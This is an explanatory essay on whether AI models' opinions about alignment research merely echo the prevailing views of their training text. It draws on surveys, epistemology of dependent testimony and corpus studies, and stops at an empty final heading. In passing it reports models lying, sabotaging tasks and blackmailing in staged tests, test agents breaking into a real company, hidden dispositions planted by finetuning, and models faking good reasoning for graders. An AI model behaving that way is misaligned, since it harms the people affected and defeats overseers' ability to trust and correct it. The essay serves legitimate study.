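# Whether AI opinions on alignment research merely repeat the prevailing views of the training text

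## What it means for a model to repeat the prevailing view

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing and then train it further to behave as an assistant. AI alignment is the field of research on how to make such systems pursue the goals people intend. Anyone can ask a language model about one of the field's many open questions and get a fluent answer with reasons.

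The source of that answer is less clear. The model may have weighed the arguments, or it may be giving the position that was most common in its training text or that its later training favoured. The difference matters to a researcher who wants a second opinion. It matters more to an overseer (the person or body that decides how far to rely on a model's judgment) who cannot fully check the answer.

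*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, whether "most current evidence of misalignment is actually models role-playing a misaligned AI". This disputed question makes a good running example. The evidence consists of cases in which models lied, hid what they could do, sabotaged tasks or blackmailed people. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces many of the worst examples to staged experiments in which researchers give a model a goal and some tools, then threaten it with shutdown or leave it a way around oversight. A sceptic can reply that the model recognised the scenario and acted out the role it suggested.

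CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), the research group that ran the poll, counted behaviour as role-playing if it came from the model enacting a persona "cued by the setup" or from a misunderstanding of the task, "rather than from stable goals that would persist across contexts". This is broader than the everyday meaning of role-playing, since it includes a model that misreads its instructions.

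CaML had already put the statement to a panel of researchers. The announcement gave the panel's size as 15, but CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* lists 14 members, who privately rated their agreement on an 11-point scale. Forum readers also cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements, an average of about 96 per statement. CaML chart the results for the role-playing statement alongside the others but give no figures in the text. Even with exact figures, the panel would be an unreliable guide to what alignment researchers think. One reader, Howie Lempel, counted about five of the 14 as mainly animal-welfare or digital-sentience researchers, and CaML accepted the criticism.

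The comments show more clearly what the dispute is about. One voter called the statement meaningless because language models have no separate modes for playing and for being serious. Others doubted that role-play explained an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into a real company, Hugging Face. Tidmarsh, one of the poll's authors, replied that the case fits both explanations, since the agents may have been acting the part that a hacking test seemed to call for, or they may have been scheming for reward. He wrote that it is a problem either way, but that the two mechanisms call for different remedies. Some researchers lean towards role-play as the explanation for particular results. In an interview written up by Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans, director of the research group TruthfulAI, discussed experiments in which a little bad code in the training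 data made a model nasty in general. He said the model is most likely playing a role.

### Where an opinion can enter a model

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Suppose a forum post in that text begins "The blackmail experiments show that". The model scores best if it continues the way such posts usually do, and whether the post is right doesn't directly affect the score. The model thereby learns the positions people take on role-playing, the arguments they use, and some sense of how common each position is and what sort of writer holds it.

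Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant, using example answers, preferences between answers, and rewards. Here an opinion can enter because someone put it there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes experiments on test models with deliberately hidden dispositions, one of which is scepticism toward AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation. An opinion can also enter sideways. If the people who compare answers happen to like balanced ones, a model may learn to call the role-playing question finely balanced, whatever the arguments look like. (A user's wording or a pasted article can sway an answer too, though that influence normally ends with the conversation.)

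### Echo and considered view

An *echo* is a stated opinion that would follow the prevailing view whether or not that view were true. A *considered view* is a stated opinion that would change if the arguments and evidence changed.

A model might agree that most evidence of misalignment is role-play. If researchers reran the blackmail experiments without any hint of drama and the tested models still pursued the same goals, a model with a considered view should shift towards disagreement once it has seen the result. A model that was only repeating the prevailing view would keep agreeing until enough people had written that they had changed their minds. If no laboratory published anything new but a thousand posts repeated that it is all role-play, training on those posts would strengthen a repeated view but give a model with a considered view little reason to change it.

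Both definitions depend on what would change the model's answer, not on whether the answer is popular or correct. A considered view will often match the prevailing one, because the prevailing one is often right. An echo can also be true, by luck or because the people it follows had good grounds. Most real cases probably lie between the two, where only some arguments would change the model's answer. A model that agrees with experts because they are experts is harder to classify. It is using evidence sensibly if it would drop the opinion on learning that the experts had never looked into the question, but echoing them if it would keep the opinion anyway.

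Asking a model for its reasons doesn't settle whether its opinion merely repeats the prevailing view. Writers on alignment usually argue for their positions, so a model that has learned a position from the training text has usually learned its standard defence too. The comments under CaML's poll alone contain enough arguments for a decent paragraph on either side of the role-playing question. Writing such a paragraph shows that the model can produce the arguments. To find out whether its opinion depends on them, someone has to change the arguments and see whether the opinion changes too.

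### Prevailing where, and among whom

"The prevailing view" is ambiguous unless we specify where or among whom it prevails. It can mean the most common position in a body of text, the most common position in some group of experts, or the position that a developer's training favours. A model could repeat one of these while contradicting the others, and surveys on AI risk give an idea of how much they can differ.

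Public writing about AI risk often quotes odds of extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a news report on the alarm that followed an Anthropic researcher's resignation post, gives them as 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher. Yet few AI researchers mention extinction when asked an open question about their worries. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 AI preprint authors to take a survey in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. The survey included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. About 3% concerned existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs.

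The 3% figure may understate concern about existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports existential risk at 3.4% of answers, alongside related categories: alignment and control at 4.0%, advanced AI at 2.0%, and disempowerment at 1.0%. Each answer could have up to three codes, so together these categories cover at most about 10% of answers. The question also asks for a single top worry, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably write "misinformation".

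In 2023, AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, four wordings of the question drew similar answers, with a median of 5%. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the question hides researchers' uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of framing the risk. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that such questions promote the idea of an existential threat. He read them and declined to take part. Consistent answers across the four wordings don't fully answer his objection, since all four are about extinction or something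 close to it.

"Half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of catastrophe" and "hardly any AI researchers worry most about catastrophe" are both defensible summaries, and a model could repeat either one as the expert consensus.

The word "experts" covers a further split. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Participants rated nine statements, and their beliefs fell into two clusters. One treats AI as a controllable tool, with overstated risks and a working off switch. The other treats it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control. The averages by profession, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), look like this:

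| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

Only about one respondent in ten was a safety researcher, so the first column is based on about ten people, most of whom came through a single Cambridge fellowship. The gap on the off switch is still large.

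Many of the other respondents barely knew the field's ideas. Instrumental convergence is the claim that intelligent agents will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever their main objective. Only 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Field mistakenly writes in the abstract that 21% "had heard of" it, an error that a person or model relying on the abstract would repeat. Field suspects that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the literature. That may be so, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, and the causation could run the other way, since people who find a worry silly may not read about it.

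Field also had each participant read a short passage, either a warning about advanced AI or an ordinary news article. Opinions barely changed in either case. So people don't meet the standard of a considered view very well either, at least not within five minutes.

A developer's preference may also differ from the most common views on forums or among safety researchers. For example, a company might want its assistant to stay neutral on whether misalignment is role-play, or to give an answer that does not alarm customers.

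### Why alignment is a hard case

In mathematics, researchers can test whether a model repeats the popular answer by using problems where that answer is provably wrong. Alignment has few such problems because few of its questions have answers that anyone can check. A reply in CaML's discussion suggested that evidence about role-playing might come from trustworthy readings of a model's internal workings as it decides, or from experiments that cleanly separate the possible causes. Weaker evidence would be behaviour that fits the story the model is in but doesn't advance any particular goal. Without such evidence, nobody can judge whether a model's opinion about role-playing is right.

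The specialist literature is also small, and Field's figures suggest that even people who publish in machine learning are unfamiliar with much of it. In a small literature, a few prolific writers can make a position the most common one in the text even if few people hold it.

Specialists also disagree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer found more opposition to such views than expected, and the field looked more split than an outsider might infer. Another of CaML's statements was that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from the interpretability tools researchers use to inspect a model's internals. CaML found that 84% of forum voters agreed, while the panel averaged only +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. A model that agreed firmly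 would match the forum but not the panel, and it is not obvious which of the two represents the prevailing view.

People inside the field also have trouble telling which views prevail. CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies* says the group started the polls partly because people it talked to had "wildly different perceptions of the balance of opinions". Some of the disagreement may be about words. One reader of the second poll wrote that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions.

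### What models answer when asked

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the extinction question from the AI Impacts survey, word for word. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings, which control how much it works through a problem before replying.

The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, the median was 5% and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23 for the researchers. Averaging each model's five runs narrows the spread a little, but the spread of single answers is still only about 6 points, based on a rough calculation from Kauk's reliability figures.

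Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing the prevailing view. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. More reasoning hardly changed the estimate, although the upper end of the models' stated uncertainty rose by 2.7 points at the maximum setting. The answer format also affects how much weight the explanations deserve. The prompt asked for the probability first and the justification last, so a model running without reasoning gave its number before writing any argument.

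The models' figure of 10% differs from the survey's median of 5% and mean of 16.2%, so if the models are repeating a prevailing view, they aren't copying it directly from the survey. The figure does match the lower of the odds that Axios found in circulation. It also matches the median in AI Impacts' 2022 survey for a version of the question about humans failing to control AI, and 88% of the models' answers named loss of control as the most likely cause. These matches may be coincidental.

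Some of the results are harder to explain as simple repetition. More expensive models gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) to 13.2% at $16. Kauk uses price as a rough stand-in for capability, so perhaps the stronger models consider something that the weaker ones miss. They may also have been trained on different text or had different post-training. Newer models agreed with one another more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points for those released from 5 March 2026 onwards, against 5.5 for the earlier ones. This could be because the models increasingly shared training data or because they were all getting better at weighing the same evidence. Kauk varied the models and how long they reasoned, but not the arguments, so the experiment doesn't show which opinions would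 change if the arguments did.

Kauk's study also used a single English prompt, and the format may matter. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, an informal exercise by a software vendor, three of five models gave a risk of 26–50%, well above nearly all the estimates in Kauk's data. This is weak evidence because the poll included only five models and framed the question differently, but it is a reason not to treat 10% as a fixed opinion.

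There seems to be no comparable measurement for the role-playing statement or for other research questions in alignment. Kauk's finding carries over to them only in part, because extinction odds are a well-known number that newspapers print, while little has been written about the role-playing question and there is no standard figure to copy. A model's answer to it may depend more on post-training, the user's wording, or the arguments.

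## When a second opinion counts as evidence

The 241 models in Kauk's study gave similar odds of extinction. If 241 people had each investigated the question and arrived at about the same number, their agreement would be strong evidence, but it would be much weaker if 240 of them had asked the first person and repeated the answer. Philosophers have analyzed this difference for human experts. Their arguments apply to language models with little change, because they concern only how one opinion depends on another and on the truth.

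### The guru and his followers

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice should choose between experts who disagree. He argued that counting the experts on each side can mislead, and gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has already heard the guru's view learns nothing more about the question from his followers, however many agree. Similarly, hearing a story from a fourth person doesn't make it more credible if all four uncritically picked up the same rumour.

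The followers share the guru's opinions, so they are exactly as reliable as he is. But their agreement adds no evidence that he is right, because they would have agreed with him even if he had been wrong.

Goldman puts this in terms of likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing some piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the old odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose an expert, X, believes a claim, H, and another expert, Y, turns out to believe it too. The ratio for the two opinions together is X's own ratio multiplied by this factor:

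P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

A blind follower is certain to agree whether H is true or false, so the factor is 1 and the odds stay where X left them. The same holds if Y goes along with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as the percentage doesn't depend on whether H is true. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector", and an echo is one that reflects the prevailing view. Explaining Goldman's argument, Alexandra (2014) says that giving weight to such a person's agreement counts the same evidence twice.

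Two opinions can be independent in this sense even if one helps you predict the other. Two good experts usually agree because both are usually right. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett gives the example of two students who each answer five-sixths of their yes-or-no questions correctly, so they must agree at least two-thirds of the time. They are fully independent if, once we know whether H is true, one student's answer doesn't help us predict the other's. Goldman's requirement is weaker, since Y only has to be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

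Y can meet this condition by reaching H without relying on X, for example by running a separate experiment. Y can also meet it by looking for objections to X's reasons that X never considered, and agreeing only if the reasons withstand them. A language model asked about role-playing has usually learned from the same papers and posts as the researchers it might agree with. Unless it can run its own experiments, most of its value as a second opinion has to come from checking their reasons.

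Goldman thinks numbers can still matter, because a novice can often presume that scientists are partly independent, since they are supposed to criticise one another. But a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. He would not tell a novice to side with creationists if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. Goldman also reports the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that we may treat opinions as independent until we have evidence that they aren't. We have such evidence for language models from the start, because developers train them to predict what people have written.

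### A worked example

Suppose a researcher starts with even odds on the claim that most current evidence of misalignment is role-play (all the figures here are invented). She finds that most of the literature supports the claim and gives this support a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3, so her odds become 7 to 3, or a probability of 70%. She then asks a language model, and its answer agrees with the literature.

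If the model would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, she should stay at 70%. If it instead agrees with the literature 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false, its agreement is 1.5 times as likely when the claim is true. Agreement therefore raises her odds from 7 to 3 to 10.5 to 3, and her belief to about 78%. Dissent is only a quarter as likely when the claim is true (10% against 40%), so it would have lowered her belief to about 37%. Before asking, she should expect an 81% chance that the model will agree and raise her confidence by about 8 percentage points, and a 19% chance that it will disagree and lower her confidence by about 33.

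| Model | Agrees if claim is true | Agrees if claim is false | Belief after agreement | Belief after dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure echo | 100% | 100% | 70% | (never dissents) |
| Noisy echo | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Near-echo | 95% | 90% | 71% | 54% |
| Partly independent | 90% | 60% | 78% | 37% |

If a model almost always repeats the prevailing view, its agreement gives a researcher almost no evidence, but its rare dissent should still make her think again. A model that repeats the prevailing view with random errors dissents more often, and its dissent isn't evidence. She can't tell from a single answer which kind of model she is using. She would need a record of how often the model had agreed with prevailing views that turned out to be right and with ones that turned out to be wrong, and few questions in alignment have been settled clearly enough to provide one.

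In the example, an echo is right 70% of the time, just like the literature. How useful it is to someone depends on what they already know. If the researcher had read nothing, a faithful echo would have raised her confidence from 50% to 70%, as much as reading the literature would have. Barnett describes a student, Dawn, who asks three reliable friends for their answers to a logic problem and adopts the most popular one. Dawn may be right more often than any of her friends, but anyone who already knows their three answers learns nothing from hers. A model that sums up a field well is like Dawn, so it is most useful to people who have read none of the field or only one part of it, such as the academic surveys but not the safety forums.

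### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that the principle behind Goldman's guru example is not true in general. As Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the debate, Coady thinks Goldman wrongly holds the probabilities fixed, as though a follower's agreement could not change what the novice thinks of the expert. Suppose a weather forecaster predicts a cold day, and sensible people who know her record believe it because she said so. A stranger who learns this has more reason to expect a cold day, because these people may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting the weather.

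Suppose the researcher in the worked example is at 70% because she is unsure about the field. She thinks it equally likely that the field is careful, and its prevailing views are right 90% of the time, or that it follows fashion, and they are right 50% of the time. A model assesses the field without looking at the claim. It adopts the prevailing views of careful fields 90% of the time and those of fashion-driven fields 30% of the time. If it adopts this one, the chance that the field is careful rises from 50% to 75%, and the claim's probability rises from 70% to 80%. The model has helped her by judging the field, even though it has no opinion of its own about role-playing.

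By the same reasoning, the model's agreement on this claim would add nothing if she already knew that it rated the field as careful. That rating also counts as evidence only once, however many of the field's opinions the model repeats. And it helps only if the model can tell careful fields from fashionable ones, which is hard if it can judge only by how confidently people write.

Coady accepts that there is some truth in Goldman's principle, and he illustrates it with economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose. The first few go by their own evidence. Once several of them agree, the next person may sensibly ignore her own evidence and go along, and after that each choice adds no new information. A hundred forum posts endorsing the role-play explanation could arise this way from the judgment of the first three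 or four writers. A model trained on all hundred would learn that the position was popular, but not how few people had examined it.

Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, goes further than Coady. In a 2013 chapter that Barnett discusses, she argues that the beliefs of equally competent people can add support even when they depend entirely on one source. In Barnett's example, you are copying from three classmates in a logic exam, all equally good at logic. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have the opposite one, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. It seems that Chad's answer shouldn't count, but Lackey replies that this depends on how he copied. If he checked Beth's answer, or at least considered whether she was reliable, he exercised judgment, and his agreement adds some support. If he copied blindly, he was irrational and so wasn't Beth's equal. On her view, his irrationality already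 explains why his agreement adds none, so a separate rule against dependent opinions is unnecessary.

Barnett disagrees. Chad blindly copies Beth, a good student, so he is as accurate as she is, but his answer adds nothing to hers. Barnett also offers a case in which everyone is rational. Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, and millions of other people can tell it from the way the chicken struts. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn judges a passing chicken to be female and the millions judge it to be male, an onlooker should be about 50% confident that it is female. The millions may never have met, but they all used the same method, so their agreement was certain in advance.

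Barnett therefore asks whether we could have predicted the second opinion from the first. If we could have predicted it with certainty, it adds nothing. This accounts for Lackey's cases too. Suppose Chad double-checks and catches half of Beth's mistakes without ever rejecting a correct answer. We can't be sure he will agree with her, so his agreement is informative. If a model checked the literature this well, its agreement would raise the researcher's belief from 70% to 82%. But if Chad makes a show of checking and never changes an answer, his agreement adds no more than if he had copied hers. A model's critical reasoning makes its agreement count as evidence only if reasoning of that kind sometimes leads it to reject the prevailing view. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates of Kauk's models, which is a mild warning, though good reasoning would also leave a sound estimate unchanged.

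Another of Barnett's cases closely fits language models. Chad copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes down the opposite. We can't predict his answer with certainty, and he is right more often than not, but once we know Beth's answer, his shows only whether he rolled a six. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model's answer departs from the literature in one run out of six, the difference may likewise be due only to chance, so variety among its answers isn't a sign of independence.

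Coady and Lackey are right that people who follow a source are often less blind than the guru's followers. Goldman's ratio can account for most of their cases, because a follower who checks the source or the claim is more likely to agree when the source is right than when it is wrong. They still disagree with Goldman about total dependence, where the chicken example seems to me to support him.

### From one model to a hundred

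An overseer could ask many models, or many copies of one model, and take the average. Statisticians have a standard formula for what this is worth. Suppose *n* estimates have errors of the same typical size, and the average correlation between the errors is *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If each error has variance *v* (its average squared size), the variance of the averaged estimate is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. An average of *m* independent estimates has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

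*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 100 copies and *r* = 0.6, *m* is 100/60.4, or about 1.7. Adding more copies hardly raises *m*, because it can never exceed 1/*r*. At the same correlation, Kauk's 241 models would also count as about 1.7 independent opinions. At *r* = 0.1, 100 copies would count as about nine.

The formula assumes that the overseer takes a simple average, that all the models are about equally accurate, and that their errors cancel out over many questions. If every model is biased in the same direction on every alignment question, averaging won't remove the bias. The correlation must also be between the models' errors, not their answers, because accurate models will give similar answers anyway. Measuring this correlation takes many questions with known answers, so it can't be inferred from the narrow spread of Kauk's estimates on a single question whose answer is unknown.

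The formula is only a rough guide for yes-or-no opinions, but it shows how much simple counting can overstate the evidence. In the worked example, the partly independent model's agreement multiplied the odds by 1.5. Treating 100 such agreements as independent would multiply the odds by about 400 quadrillion and make the researcher practically certain. Treating them as 1.7 opinions would roughly double the odds, raising her confidence from 70% to about 82%.

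The classic argument for trusting a majority is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and the voters' errors are independent, then a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If the 101 voters are copies of one another, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single voter.

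Dependence can even make a group less accurate than its members. For example, three reviewers might answer ten questions and all get the same four right. If only one reviewer is right on each of the other six, and each reviewer is right on two of those, then every reviewer scores six out of ten but the majority scores four. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* applies jury theorems to disputes among philosophers, where both sides had argued about whether dependence makes a majority less reliable without estimating how much.

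### People inherit their views too

Human researchers also get their opinions from shared sources. They read the same forums, and most of the safety researchers in Field's survey had come through the same fellowship. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that human researchers doing the same work would face the same problems of judgment. A worry about AI judgment is therefore no reason to prefer a plan that relies on human alignment researchers.

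Whole fields can also follow a bad lead. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, a press article on plans to automate safety research, recalls an influential 2006 paper on the role of amyloid proteins in Alzheimer's disease. The paper contained clear evidence of fraud, yet by Transformer's account the hypothesis it supported guided the field for nearly 20 years. (The broader amyloid hypothesis is older than the paper and never rested on it alone.)

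People's dependence on one another is a good reason to discount their agreement, but it doesn't make a model's agreement stronger evidence. If the model learned from the same sources as the people, it adds little to what they have already contributed.

People may be more independent than models because they have different teachers, run their own experiments, and can make a name by proving a colleague wrong. Researchers' answers to the extinction question also varied far more than the answers from Kauk's models. Some of that variety may come from real differences in evidence, but careless guesses also vary, and Barnett's die shows that noise can look like independence. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly alignment researchers' errors correlate, so it is too early to say confidently whether people or models are more independent.

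### How much independence deference needs

Deference means acting on an AI's judgment without being able to check it fully. In the full version that Redwood Research discusses, AIs would do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, manage other risks and make the strategic decisions. Redwood mostly rejects the common objection that good judgment in this area must be very hard to achieve because safety researchers disagree so much. It suggests that judgment comparable to that of Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo or Nate Soares would probably be enough, even though the four disagree a great deal about AI risk. Poor judgment might make the work several times less efficient, but experiments would settle many disputes, and there would be enough AI labour to pursue several approaches at once. The early AIs could also improve the judgment of later ones. Redwood assumes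 throughout that developers have separately ruled out AIs that scheme against them.

This standard concerns the quality of a model's judgment, and a model could meet it without being very independent of the people it learned from. But copying their conclusions wouldn't be enough. A model that had learned what Soares thinks, but not how to weigh evidence as he does, would have little to go on when a new question came up.

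Redwood also suggests combining several epistemic strategies (ways of weighing evidence and forming beliefs) so that the result doesn't depend on any one of them. Correlated errors would limit the benefit. Under the effective-number formula, four strategies run on the same model, with errors correlated at 0.6, would be worth about 1.4 independent opinions. Redwood recognises part of the problem, warning that training might give AIs biases that people don't have, and proposes testing how different strategies perform. If the tests showed that the strategies failed on different questions, combining them would be worth much more.

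Independence matters most when one AI checks another. Suppose a reviewer misses a fifth of the serious errors in a piece of research. Three independent reviewers would all miss a given error less than 1% of the time, while three copies with the same blind spots would still miss a fifth of the errors. An overseer can reasonably use a model whose judgments aren't independent for a job it does well, but should hesitate to count that model's approval as a safeguard.

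Other writers doubt that imitation can produce good enough judgment at all. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to*, Clymer (2025) summarises a worry held by the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI's help with alignment because they don't know how to solve it. If they train a model on their own attempts and reward the answers they like, it will repeat their mistakes in polished form. Grading research is easier than producing it, but perhaps not by much. Clymer recalls how confused people were in 2021 about whether Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano was right about the speed of AI progress, even though both sets of arguments were available to them.

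Clymer replies that graders don't need to know the right answers if they can recognise good ways of looking for them. Developers would score a model on how well it updates its beliefs from evidence and identifies the important uncertainties. They would choose questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid topics like gun control. They would train several models under slightly different conditions to act as a panel of advisers. They could test the training by holding back recent research and seeing whether the models rediscovered it. Clymer hopes that models that learn to seek the truth on questions people can grade will keep doing so on questions that people can't.

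A training method meant to reward good reasoning can also reward reasoning that only looks good. One commenter on Clymer's essay objected that models would learn to appear to update their beliefs virtuously, and that telling the difference takes as much time and expertise as grading any other research. Clymer answered that models trained to find subtle mistakes should learn to catch the kinds that people can identify. That answer doesn't cover the mistakes people tend to miss, where an independent adviser would be most useful.

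Clymer also suggests a fallback in which developers train models to imitate the most reasonable people from many ideological backgrounds, then let the imitations research and debate for a long time. To the extent that the imitations were faithful, trusting them would be at least as good as trusting the people. The commenter replied that anyone who could make such faithful imitations would have more or less solved alignment already. Clymer's argument works if the imitations are faithful, but most of the difficulty is in making them faithful on questions the people never answered.

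In an essay from a series on how to solve the alignment problem, Joe Carlsmith says people could evaluate AI research by examining the output, such as a paper, or the process that produced it. People do both with human colleagues. A researcher reading a colleague's argument usually has good evidence that the colleague was trying to get things right, which makes up for some of what she can't verify. She has less such evidence about a model, so she has to rely more on evaluating the output. Examining the process is especially important when a model may be echoing its training text, since good arguments in the output don't rule that out.

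Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science in that experiments can prove a model wrong. He is more worried about conceptual research, where people evaluate arguments mainly by thinking about them and already disagree about which existing work is good. He proposes automating the empirical work first and using it to improve the methods for evaluating everything else. This could work for the role-playing question if experiments can separate the possible causes. It will help less where people disagree about what would count as an answer.

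Wei Dai, who has written for years about AI and philosophy, has similar doubts about whether imitating existing work would produce sound philosophy. Philosophers rarely get a result that shows one of them to be wrong, so a model trained on their writing could learn to argue like them without getting better at reaching the truth. Redwood's list of hard-to-check tasks includes such philosophical questions, for example which decision theory an AI should use. The best reply is again that human philosophers have the same difficulty and have made some progress anyway, partly by finding faults in one another's arguments. A model could do that too, but whether it would find faults that its sources had overlooked depends on how independent it is of them.

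Some supporters of deference argue that there are no better alternatives. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, told Transformer that if progress speeds up, "you don't have better options". Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, was more concerned about the models' output, calling them "better at saying things that sound right than things that are right". Greenblatt may be right, but a shortage of good advisers doesn't make a model's opinion more informative. Alignment researchers told Transformer that they knew of no public benchmark for whether a model was ready to do safety research on its own, and no consensus on what "good enough" would mean.

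## Studies that trace models' opinions to their training text

How much weight a model's agreement deserves depends on what the model took from its training text. A few developers publish this text, so researchers can examine it directly. Some studies compare the balance of opinion in the text with the balance in the model's answers. Others estimate which documents made a single answer more likely. Nearly all of this work concerns politics, simple mathematics or chatbot behaviour, so it bears only indirectly on opinions about alignment research.

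### Comparing a corpus with a model's answers

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared eight models' opinions on 32 US Supreme Court cases with those in five corpora (large collections of text) and those of the American public. The cases covered subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. An earlier survey had asked at least 1,500 people to choose between two positions on each case. The team gave each model the same choices 30 times per case, in six versions of the prompt, and recorded how often it sided with the Court.

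To measure each corpus's position on a case, the researchers searched it for keywords, such as "lethal injection" and the names of the parties. Llama-3-70B, a language model from Meta, then rated how far each document supported the Court's decision, from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the average as the corpus's position. In a small check, these ratings correlated with human ones at 0.68.

The clearest results come from two versions of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, because only these were trained on exactly the corpus studied, Dolma. Across the 32 cases, their answers correlated with Dolma's positions at 0.63 and 0.57, and correlations this strong would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Squaring them suggests that the text's position accounts for about a third to two-fifths of the variation in the answers. Neither version's answers correlated significantly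 with surveyed opinion.

Xu and colleagues also used a Williams test, which checks whether a model correlates significantly more strongly with one source than with another. Both OLMo versions and OpenAI's GPT-4o correlated significantly more strongly with Dolma and two other corpora than with the surveyed groups. The pattern didn't hold for every model. Llama-3-70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, a corpus similar to its training data, and at 0.48 with Democratic respondents, a difference that could easily be chance. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, showed no significant correlation with the corpora closest to its own training data. T0, an older open model, correlated significantly only with the public as a whole.

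*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used broader questions and random samples of text instead of keyword searches. The current version covers OLMo 3 7B, Falcon2-11B and Pythia-12B, which the team chose because their training corpora don't overlap. The team sampled roughly 200,000 to 500,000 documents from each dataset. They used two language models to identify the politically slanted documents and a third, GPT-5.4 mini, to classify whether each one supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration. They calculated a dataset's stance on a policy as the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the sum of the two.

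For the models' stances, the team used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, varying the wording and the instructions. The correlations between text and answers averaged 0.88:

| Model | Training data | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, before post-training | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, after its first post-training stage | Examples from that stage | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
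| Falcon2-11B | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia-12B | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

These correlations look much stronger than those for the Supreme Court cases, but each is calculated from only eight policies, so the intervals are wide. With eight points, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and Pythia's falls short. An earlier version of the paper, which tested OLMo 2, found a similar average of 0.87.

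### Why a match is hard to interpret

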